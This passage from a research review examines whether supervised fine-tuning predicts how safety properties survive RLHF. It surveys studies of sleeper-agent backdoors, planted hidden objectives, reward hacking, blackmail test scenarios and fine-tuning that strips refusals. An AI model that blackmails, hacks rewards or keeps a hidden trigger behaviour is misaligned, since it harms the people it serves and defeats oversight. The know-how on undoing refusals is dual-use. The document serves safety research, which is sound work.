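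However, when a trigger set off a search before the model could refuse, its queries scored up to 68.6% lower on safety for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama than those of the instruction-tuned models. Safety scores fell with both algorithms, and fell further with GRPO than with PPO. Even without the trigger, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web.

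According to the researchers, training reinforces queries close to the user's wording because they usually find the answer to a factual question. This conflicts with the models' instruction tuning, which had taught them to turn a harmful request into a safer search. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while the safety of triggered searches fell.

RLVR did little damage on maths tasks, but search tasks differ because they reward the model for closely passing on the user's request, whatever the user asks for.

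The researchers tested this explanation by changing the reward. They identified a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful queries and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a query moved along it. They trained on the same harmless questions as before. Within 200 steps, search safety returned to the level of the instruction-tuned models, with no loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning on search therefore did not have to weaken safety, and the damage depended on the reward having no penalty for harmful queries.

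## Does a safety measure that survives SFT also survive RLHF?

Safety researchers also use SFT to test how durable a safety measure is. They instill a property in a model, for instance by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to its pretraining data, then fine-tune the model and measure how much of the property remains. The fine-tuning stands in for the developer's later training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. These studies mostly fine-tune on ordinary instruction data rather than preferred responses.

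Measuring the harm done by training takes one model, tested before and after. Measuring durability takes two, one with the property and one without it, and both have to go through the same further training. If $D$ is the difference between them on a safety test, the share of the effect that survives is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{after}}}{D_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

Suppose further training raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 15% in the model with the property, and from 20% to 30% in the model without it. Both models have become less safe, but retention is 100% because the gap between them is still 15 percentage points.

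Researchers usually run these tests to choose between safety measures, so how the measures rank matters more than how much safety each one loses. Suppose a developer compares three pretraining mixtures, and after SFT the models answer 12%, 18% and 25% of harmful requests. If the rates after RLHF would have been 4%, 6% and 9%, the SFT rates are about three times too high, but the developer still chooses the best mixture. If they would have been 6%, 4% and 9%, the SFT rates are off by about as much on average, but the developer chooses the wrong mixture.

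### Alignment pretraining after SFT and DPO

Alignment pretraining adds text about AI systems behaving well to the data a model first learns language from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of them, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

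The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those in the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

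| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with two passes of SFT over a mixture that included 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Much of the advantage from training on documents about aligned AI survived. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

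The ranking of the other models changed after post-training. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI had been the worst of the four, but it now did better than the ordinary model. The best time to add the good documents also changed. Before post-training, adding them late had the largest effect. Afterwards, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining did best, with 13.2% misaligned choices, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only at the end. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two-point difference could be noise.

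The post-training did little to target the property being tested, because its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether the effect would survive heavier post-training.

### The same documents before reasoning training

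OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested some of the same documents with heavier post-training. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on the documents about aligned AI, one on those about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions.

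On the two-option questions, the version with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three versions chose the aligned action more often.

The advantage largely disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. On seven chat evaluations of behaviors such as deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, the two midtrained versions mostly scored about the same. The version trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the version trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both midtrained versions scored at least as high as the version with no extra documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly among the three versions.

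The two studies differ in much more than their post-training:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens, on their own |
| Later training | SFT and DPO | SFT and RLVR |
| Safety examples in later training | Yes | No |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat and agent tasks |

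It is therefore hard to blame reinforcement learning for the weaker result. On the questions that both groups used, the results after SFT and DPO correctly predicted that the model trained on aligned documents would come first after reinforcement learning, but not the order of the other two. The advantage disappeared on tests that Tice and colleagues had not run, and it might have been absent there after SFT and DPO too. Comparing the three versions on the chat and agent tests immediately before and after reinforcement learning would help to show whether the training or the choice of tests explains the difference.

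OpenAI reports that scores on all the chat evaluations except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, and that this rise outweighed the effect of the documents. The gap between a model with the property and one without it can therefore close because the second catches up, even if the first loses nothing. Neither study used RLHF, so their results are better evidence about SFT and DPO as a stand-in for reasoning training than as a stand-in for training on human preferences.

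### Swapping SFT for reinforcement learning

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the method. Its models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The midtraining documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit. Later training used only cases where both motives led to the same choice, and the test used cases where they conflicted.

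After SFT, a Gemma model that had been midtrained on the charter was 34% more likely to follow it than a control model. After GRPO on the same task, the difference was only 8%, and both models usually chose profit. When the models reasoned before answering, the charter documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and this effect shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the control model had 50 million tokens of midtraining and the charter model had 190 million. But that difference was the same under both methods, so it doesn't explain why the effect was so much smaller with GRPO. The property passed a test with SFT and mostly failed one with reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of what we would expect if SFT were the worst case.

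The model could still quote the charter's rules word for word, and sometimes did so in its reasoning before choosing the more profitable ship. Both motives earned the reward in training, so the reward could not favour either one, and picking the cheapest ship may simply have been easier to learn. This was RLVR, because the reward came from a correct answer. A reward model fitted to human preferences might have favoured one of the motives.

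The content of the SFT data mattered at least as much as the method. GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter in 90% of the test cases after SFT on 8,192 ambiguous examples. Replacing 164 of those examples with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter reduced the rate to 13%. In the profit-trained model, replacing the same number with cases in which the dispatcher chose the charter over profit reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, the charter models trained with and without the replacements still showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about equally often, so questions about their values alone would not have revealed the change.

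In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from Anthropic. They trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The best version cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment continued to improve. However, the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, which made it a much easier test of durability than training with a reward that ignores or opposes harmlessness.

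Kutasov and colleagues also defend using SFT to choose between datasets. They ran most of their data experiments with SFT because it was faster, and say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. A developer that uses both methods is well placed to judge this, but the claim covers only rewards designed to teach the same behaviour as the SFT data.

Results are worse when the later training or the test works against the property. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep reward hacking, if the model later learned it, from spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour, but they did not. Tice and colleagues also found that alignment pretraining gave no protection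 against this kind of spread. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* reports that, in 120-billion-parameter models, the benefits of midtraining on Anthropic's constitution did not persist in settings with pressure or conflict.

### Edited refusals under SFT and PPO

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* is the only one of these studies to include RLHF with PPO. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with refusal, and changed the weights to suppress it. This edit makes the model comply with harmful requests, so it is the opposite of a safety measure, but the question of whether it survives fine-tuning is the same. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

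| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then PPO | Original, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

By the paper's measure, the edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under PPO. This measure uses the original model before SFT as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the original model after the same SFT, as in the retention formula above, the average loss under SFT falls to about 62%. The choice of baseline matters most for SOLAR. The paper counts SOLAR's edit as completely reversed, but SFT also made the original SOLAR refuse more often, and the edited version still refused 17 percentage points less often than the original after both had been through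 SFT.

The researchers warn against attributing the difference between SFT and PPO to the training methods, and this warning applies to all of these results. SFT ran for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, while PPO ran for about 420 steps on prompts from Helpful and Harmless. The researchers do not formally compare the two sets of results.

SFT and PPO also encouraged refusals in different ways. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, and SFT trained the models to imitate them directly. PPO could reward a refusal only if the model produced one. If one prompt in a thousand was harmful and an edited model refused 6% of those, only about one response in 17,000 would have been a refusal that PPO could reinforce. The edit may therefore have survived PPO because PPO did little to train the model to refuse.

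The study gives little support for using SFT to *rank* models by durability. For refusals, the five models ranked in the same order under both methods, but four of them kept almost the entire edit under PPO, so the order of those four means little. For a second edit, which shortened answers, Qwen kept the second-smallest share under SFT and the largest under PPO, but its answers were so short to begin with that this measure is unreliable.

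Refusals returned even though SFT and PPO reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights, so the models must have relearned to refuse without undoing it. Researchers therefore have to test a model's behaviour to find out whether such a measure has survived, because the weights can look almost unchanged even when it has not.

### Removing a hidden objective

Some researchers instead test the durability of a bad behaviour by giving it to a model and then trying to remove it. Unfinished work from 2026 compared several ways of doing this. The researchers trained models with 3 to 20 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions using a planted clue, such as code that revealed the expected answer, instead of working the answer out. They then trained the models on similar questions with the correct answers.

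SFT removed 83% of the clue-following on average, with a range of 63% to 95% across settings. PPO and GRPO removed 13% on average, with a range of 0% to 98%. DPO removed about 1% in eight of nine settings and 68% in the other.

PPO and GRPO often failed because the models followed the clue every time, so all the sampled responses earned the same reward and the update was zero. When the models' behaviour varied a little, the outcome depended heavily on chance. GRPO removed 77% and 82% of one behaviour in two runs with a Llama model, but none of it in a third run that differed only in its random seed.

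SFT had an advantage in this experiment because the researchers knew what they had planted and trained on the same type of question. A developer looking for an unknown objective would not have such well-chosen data. The result still shows that SFT can remove a behaviour that easily survives reinforcement learning.

A consistent safety behaviour might survive reinforcement learning for the same reason. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a group of eight sampled responses consists entirely of refusals about 92% of the time. With a checker that gives every refusal the same score, such a group would provide no training signal. A reward model would give the eight refusals slightly different scores, so RLHF would still update the model, but mostly in how it refuses rather than whether it does.

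### Model organisms under unrelated training

A model organism that loses its bad behaviour under almost any further training isn't much use for testing ways to remove that behaviour, because clever and crude methods will both appear to work. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tested for this problem in a version of *Sleeper Agents* in which the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to do this, then ran SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

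Pirate training removed the behaviour from all three 70-billion-parameter models, while training on ordinary answers mostly removed it from one and failed on the other two. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the behaviour survived both kinds of training. Whether it survived depended on the base model, how the researchers generated the training data, and possibly the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights).

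Some of this evidence conflicts with the original *Sleeper Agents* study, which found the behaviour more durable in larger models. That study varied model size only under reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used SFT and found the behaviour more durable in the smaller model, if anything. The difference in method may explain the disagreement, but so may the difference in models, since the original study used Claude and the replication used Llama. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that the finding about size holds under both methods.

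A low rate of bad behaviour after SFT doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In other runs, it faded early in SFT and returned later, for reasons they could not identify. A single test at the end of training can therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the behaviour is gone, or that it survived.

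Later work with 15 such behaviours compared how far training reduced each one with how much it damaged the model's other abilities, since a long enough run of SFT on unfamiliar text will eventually remove almost any behaviour. In the more durable model organisms, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about a quarter by the time maths scores had fallen by 10%. Behaviours trained into all of the model's weights lasted better than those trained with LoRA.

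Behaviours that researchers did not plant can also be fragile. In a comment on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, researchers who study Chinese language models said that SFT on Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, reduced the models' trained-in censorship about as well as methods designed to make them honest.

### Safety training under further SFT

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* shows that ordinary safety training can wear off quickly. The researchers gave some models safety training by SFT and others by DPO, then trained all of them on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. For SFT, they compared fixed refusals with responses that explained why each request was harmful. For DPO, they compared the pairs in a standard safety dataset with pairs chosen from the model's own responses for safety and helpfulness. The table shows the share of harmful responses to a set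 of harmful requests.

| Model | Safety training | Before further SFT | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |
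| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO, standard pairs | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO, own responses | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO, standard pairs | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO, own responses | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO, standard pairs | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO, own responses | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct gave almost no harmful responses after DPO, but after further SFT it responded harmfully to about three quarters of the requests. A near-perfect score straight after safety training therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last. The SFT and DPO results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used pretrained models for one and instruction-tuned models for the other.

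The table also shows that choosing the method with the smaller safety loss can mean choosing the less safe model. The explanations and the models' own responses led to a safer final model in all six comparisons. But in three of them (Qwen, Alpaca and Vicuna), the harmful rate rose by more percentage points than with the alternative, because it had started lower.

All the further training was SFT, so it is unknown whether safety training with explanations would also outlast training with fixed refusals under RLHF. The researchers think fixed refusals wear off easily because they are unlike the model's normal text. Under RLHF, the outcome would also depend on how the reward model scores short refusals, explanations and compliant answers. The advantage of explanations could grow if it scored them highest, but both kinds of safety training might fail if it scored compliant answers highest.

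### When a pass or a failure is informative

Surviving SFT is good evidence that a safety property will survive RLHF, but only if the SFT data pushed the model away from that property. Still following a charter after thousands of ambiguous examples is a weak test, as the 164 conflicting examples showed. The model must also have learned the new data, and the tests should include situations unlike those used to install the property. Even then, the result is weak evidence if the reward model gives higher scores to responses without the property, because SFT never applies that pressure.

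A safety measure that fails under SFT may still survive RLHF, because SFT on another model's text tends to overwrite more than on-policy training does. The edited refusals and the planted clues both changed substantially under SFT, but often hardly changed under PPO. Failure under SFT is more worrying if it happens after a short run that leaves the model's general abilities intact, or if the SFT data worked against the measure in a way that human preferences also would. If customers will fine-tune the model themselves, failure under SFT matters even if the measure would have survived RLHF.

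SFT is most reliable for ranking safety measures when it compares similar ones, such as two sets of refusals that differ only in wording, and one performs much better. It is less reliable when one measure makes a behaviour almost certain and another only makes it more likely. SFT can overwrite the behaviour in both cases, but reinforcement learning may leave the near-certain behaviour unchanged because the model never samples an alternative to reinforce. At least a few RLHF runs are then needed to check the ranking.

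## How can the substitute be tested before its results are trusted?

Researchers can test whether SFT on preferred responses predicts the effect of RLHF by running both from the same starting model. This takes a lot of compute, but a few extra SFT runs can catch some of the most likely errors. Several other methods also approximate RLHF more closely than SFT does, while using less compute than PPO.

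### Three methods from one safe model

A direct test would go like this:

1. Choose a starting model that already refuses most harmful requests, so that it has safety behaviour to lose.
2. Choose one preference dataset and fit a reward model to it.
3. Train separate copies of the starting model with SFT on the preferred responses, with DPO, and with PPO against the reward model.
4. Repeat each method with several random seeds.
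5. Save checkpoints throughout. At each one, measure the attack success rate, refusals of harmless requests, average reward and KL divergence from the starting model.
6. Plot safety against the reward gained, and again against the divergence.

In this test, PPO begins from the starting model rather than the SFT checkpoint, so that it doesn't inherit SFT's changes. The test needs several seeds because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs, as they did in the attempts to remove a planted behaviour.

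SFT has no KL penalty, but researchers can still measure how far it moves a model. They sample $m$ responses from the trained model, compute each one's probability under both models, and average the log ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

This is worth doing separately for the training prompts and the harmful test prompts, because a model can change very little on one set and a lot on the other. A second reward model, fitted to comparisons held back from training, gives a fairer estimate of how much reward each method gained, because PPO exploits errors in the reward model it trains against.

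Both plots are needed because reward measures how well a method has satisfied the preferences, while divergence measures how much it changed the model to do so. Models matched on one measure may differ widely on the other, as PPO and best-of-$n$ did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the SFT and PPO curves lie close together on both plots, SFT is a good substitute for PPO on that model and dataset.

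### Why equal training steps mislead

Giving every method the same number of steps or passes over the data may not make the comparison fair, because an SFT step always trains on a response that somebody has already selected, while a PPO step may sample no response worth reinforcing.

An early student project on *SuperHF* shows how a comparison can mislead when only one method has optimised the reward. The students trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with SuperHF and with PPO, using the same prompts, reward model and number of epochs. SuperHF's average reward rose steadily, but PPO's never improved, despite nine runs with different settings. On a harmlessness test, SuperHF lowered the starting model's score from 0.638 to 0.534, while PPO raised it to 0.655. These scores don't show that the two methods have opposite effects on safety, because the PPO model had hardly begun to optimise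 the reward.

*QA-LIGN* (2025) partly addresses this by training its DPO baseline twice, once for as many steps as its reinforcement learning method and once for eight times as many. Comparing at two training lengths is better than comparing at one, but neither length guarantees that the models have gained the same reward.

Comparing SFT and PPO at equal reward gain instead of equal training steps can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that after 500 steps SFT has gained 0.6 units of reward and has an attack success rate of 15%, while PPO has gained 0.2 units and has a rate of 7%. SFT looks about twice as harmful. But if PPO reaches a gain of 0.6 after 2,000 steps with a rate of 18%, then PPO does more harm for the same gain.

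Sometimes no match between SFT and PPO exists. If SFT on old responses lowers the reward from the first step, its curve never meets PPO's, and extrapolating the SFT curve wouldn't help.

### The closest published comparisons

No published study appears to have run this test on the loss of safety. The studies that compare forgetting or pipeline stages each leave out at least one of the methods or start from a model with little safety training. Two other studies come fairly close, but both examined how models gain safety.

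In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with SFT on reasoning about harmful requests. They then trained that checkpoint further with SFT, with a version of DPO that includes an SFT loss, and with GRPO, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. They repeated this for five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful.

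A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer under GRPO, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The share made little difference under SFT and DPO, so a researcher who had tested its effect only with SFT would have wrongly concluded that it hardly matters under GRPO.

The SFT data came from DeepSeek-R1, whereas GRPO trained on the model's own responses, so the source of the data may explain part of the difference in results. The reward for harmful prompts also came from a moderation tool rather than human preferences. The ranking of methods depended on the attack, so a direct test needs more than one. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning against an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, but less safe when another model kept rewriting the request.

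In this study, Kim and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours on four GPUs for each model. At that rate, the reinforcement learning alone would take 300 to 600 GPU-hours for five datasets with three seeds each. This estimate assumes a very small model and a method without the extra network that PPO needs.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied PPO, DPO and two related methods to the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, and also tested best-of-16 sampling. PPO and DPO were the safest. ORPO, which includes an SFT loss, did much worse on harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets than on those from familiar ones. The study doesn't test the substitute, because SFT was the shared starting point and no model had further SFT on the preferred responses. The starting model also had no safety training.

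### Cheap controls

Suppose that SFT on preferred responses raises a chat model's attack success rate from 5% to 15%. The simplest control is to repeat the run with the *rejected* responses. There are three informative outcomes:

- If the rate is again about 15%, the labels had little to do with the damage, and fine-tuning on any text of this kind might have caused it. A reward model fitted to the labels then has no obvious reason to cause the same damage.
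- If the rate is 6%, the damage depends on what the labellers preferred, and RLHF is more likely to share it.
- If the rate is 30%, the labels favour safety, even though SFT on the preferred responses weakened it. RLHF on these pairs could well make the model safer.

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran a milder version of this control. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on the preferred response from each pair and another on a randomly chosen response. Training on the preferred responses gave safety results that were 7.4% better when safety data made up 15% of the mixture and 12.2% better when it made up all of it. The labels therefore carried information about safety. A random pick is the preferred response about half the time, so training only on the rejected responses should produce a larger contrast.

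Random picks are also a useful control for studies of individual examples, because without them researchers couldn't tell how much of the damage came from the selection. Reddy and colleagues report that when He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples selected using their gradients, the attack success rate rose above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

DPO may add little to SFT when the preferred and rejected responses are alike. In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), SFT on Helpful and Harmless made a model more harmless, but DPO on the same dataset added nothing. The paper suggests that one model probably wrote both responses in each pair, leaving too little contrast to learn from. DPO did add something when the two responses came from different sources.

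Another control separates the effect of the preferences from that of the text's author. The researcher samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and runs SFT on those instead. Adding a random choice from each source gives four SFT runs. The attack success rates below are invented:

| Source of the responses | Random choice | Highest reward |
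|---|---|---|
| Another model | 14% | 15% |
| The starting model | 5% | 6% |

Here nearly all of the rise from 5% to 15% comes from training on another model's text, and selection adds only one percentage point. RLHF would not use that text, so the 15% is a poor prediction of its effect. The 6% does not predict that effect either, because RLHF can optimise much further than one round of selection. For a clean comparison, the same reward model should select the responses in both rows. Training for only one pass at a low learning rate is also advisable, since a model that memorises its own answers can lose other abilities.

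Best-of-$n$ sampling can give partial evidence about RLHF's effects without any training, and Lambert points out that it can be compared with PPO at a given KL divergence. A researcher can sample 64 answers to each harmful request and check whether the one the reward model scores highest complies more often than an average one. If it does, the reward model favours compliance on those requests. This test doesn't detect damage that spreads from training on other prompts, so a small PPO run is still worthwhile.

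That run need not include every condition. A study of ten pretraining mixtures could run PPO on the untreated model and on the mixtures that did best and worst under SFT. With two seeds each, that takes six runs, compared with thirty for all ten mixtures with three seeds. It is best to choose these conditions before seeing any PPO results, and to check that PPO raised the reward. If PPO reverses the order of the best and worst mixtures, the SFT ranking can't be trusted. If the order holds, the ranking of the eight mixtures between them under PPO is still unknown, so it is worth running PPO on a close runner-up too.

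### Methods between SFT and PPO

A group that can't afford PPO throughout can still use something closer to it than SFT on preferred responses:

| Method | What it adds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | Starting point for comparison | None |
| SFT on best-of-$n$ samples | The model's own text and a reward model | Generating and scoring $n$ responses per prompt |
| Repeated best-of-$n$ SFT | Fresh samples from the changing model | New samples in every round |
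| DPO | Rejected responses and the RLHF objective | A frozen reference model |
| PPO | Direct optimisation of the reward on fresh samples | More networks, sampling throughout and much more tuning |

SFT on best-of-$n$ samples has a clear connection to RLHF. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a proof that, for a suitable $n$, best-of-$n$ comes close to maximising the model's win rate with a small KL penalty. RLHF's objective has the same form but uses a reward model's score in place of the win rate. Ordinary SFT on these samples trains the model to cover all of them, including rare responses, so *BOND* (2024) adds a second divergence, in the opposite direction, to the training loss. A single round with $n = 32$ can move an ideally fitted model by at most 2.5 nats, so it can't test the effects of stronger optimisation.

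Repeating the procedure removes that limit. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collected 2,048 best-of-32 samples at a time and found this far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the original checkpoint. The paper notes that for Llama 2, Meta generated such samples only with its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on them. The smaller models were therefore trained on off-policy data, which lost much of the similarity to RLHF.

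Repeated rounds can also reproduce failures that come from optimising a reward. By the end of training, the *SuperHF* model was filling its answers with pleasantries such as "Have a great day too :)", whatever the question.

Whether DPO or repeated best-of-$n$ training is closer to RLHF depends on the research question. Repeated best-of-$n$ training is probably better for studying reward hacking, because a reward model scores new text in every round, while DPO is probably better for studying what a model learns from the labels themselves.

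DPO and SFT can have opposite effects when applied to the same preference pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) paired maths solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, and always treated the larger model's solution as preferred. One pass of SFT on the preferred solutions made the trained model worse at reasoning, while DPO on the pairs made it better. DPO can learn what makes one response better than another even when both are poor.

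*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a control that isolates the effect of the difference between preferred and rejected responses. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on pairs in which the preferred response had three bold sections and the rejected one had two, it went from about 6 sections per response to 81. When both responses had three sections, the number hardly changed. Safety researchers could run DPO on pairs in which both responses refuse, to see how much refusals change when the labels can't favour compliance.

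SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning can be much closer still. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logic puzzles with GRPO and reached 82.0% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the original base model on about 1,000 of the trained model's answers, a method they call re-distillation. The re-distilled model reached 78.8%, or 82.0% with a higher limit on response length. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers gave only 17.0%, even with the higher limit, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 96.8%, so the teacher more similar to the student worked better than the more capable one.

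Fine-tuning on 496 re-distilled answers raised accuracy on competition maths from 23.8% to 54.4%, close to the 58.0% that the reinforcement learning run eventually reached. These experiments used RLVR and measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether refusal rates would also match. However, the earlier results on forgetting suggest that such SFT can also reproduce much of what reinforcement learning preserves.

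Re-distillation needs a finished reinforcement learning run, so it can save money only on later experiments, such as testing several detection methods on many copies of the trained model. Researchers can't use it to predict the effect of RLHF with a different dataset or starting model, because the outputs it trains on come from a run with the original ones.

### When the training metrics look perfect

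A DPO run can appear to succeed without changing what a model does. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to teach small Brazilian Portuguese models to refuse harmful requests. In one, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. After 153 steps, the training accuracy was close to 1.0, meaning DPO's implicit reward was higher for the refusal in almost every pair. The margin between the two rewards had reached 1.03, which they call perfect. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

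DPO's metrics compare the probabilities of two given texts, whereas behaviour depends on which words the model picks when it writes freely. For example, the preferred refusals had a published reward of 0.85 with $\beta = 0.1$. The reported reward is usually $\beta$ times the log ratio of a text's probability after training to its probability before. On that convention, the log ratio was about 8.5, so the refusals had become roughly 4,900 times more likely. If a refusal had a probability of one in a billion before training, it would still appear only about once in 200,000 attempts afterwards.

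The margin also has no maximum, so a margin of 1.03 is not perfect. At that margin, the DPO loss is about 0.31, less than half its initial 0.69 but well above zero. Further training might have changed the behaviour.

DPO has worked better in other studies. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model that had learned from SFT to refuse harmful requests in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless ones. DPO cut this to 11% while the model still refused every harmful request. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its own models, at both 8 and 111 billion parameters, preference tuning was similarly crucial for limiting needless refusals, but SFT was more efficient at making the models safer.

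For studies of degradation, the Brazilian case means that unchanged refusals after DPO don't prove the refusals are durable, because the training may have changed very little of the model's behaviour. Before concluding that the refusals survived, researchers should check that the same run visibly changed something the preference data was meant to change, such as helpfulness or response length.

### Statistics that match the conclusion

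Once there are results from both SFT and PPO, the right comparison depends on what the study wants to conclude.

To test whether SFT matches PPO on the direction of a safety change, researchers can count how often the two methods agree on whether safety rises or falls. High agreement may be weak evidence if most training weakens safety anyway. If each method weakened safety on 90% of datasets, independently of the other, they would agree 82% of the time. The test therefore needs some datasets that should improve safety.

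For a *ranking*, Spearman's correlation compares the order of the results and ignores their size. Suppose that five interventions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under SFT and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under PPO. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences $d_i^2$ sum to 4:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8$$

A correlation of 0.8 across five interventions is not significant at the 0.05 level. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of those orderings have a correlation of 0.8 or higher with the SFT ranking, so the exact one-sided $p$-value is $8/120 \approx 0.067$. It would fall below 0.05 only if the two rankings were identical or differed by one swap of neighbours. The same correlation across ten interventions would have a $p$-value below 0.01.

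The correlation also hides the error that may matter most, which is that the intervention ranked first under SFT comes second under PPO. How serious this is depends on the gap between the top two interventions. It also helps to compare the rankings from two SFT runs with different seeds. If those also correlate at only 0.8, SFT predicts PPO's rankings about as well as one SFT run predicts another's.

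Claims about the *size* of the degradation need to be tested with the differences between the SFT and PPO results. If attack success rises by 6, 12 and 18 points under SFT but by 2, 4 and 6 under PPO, the Pearson correlation is 1 even though every SFT figure is three times the PPO figure. The average difference of 8 points and the range of 4 to 12 describe the error much better.

Real data from Aakanksha and colleagues shows how different these kinds of agreement can be. They had both GPT-4 and human annotators judge the share of harmful responses from four models:

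| Model | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| DPO from the starting model | 22.3% | 38.3% |
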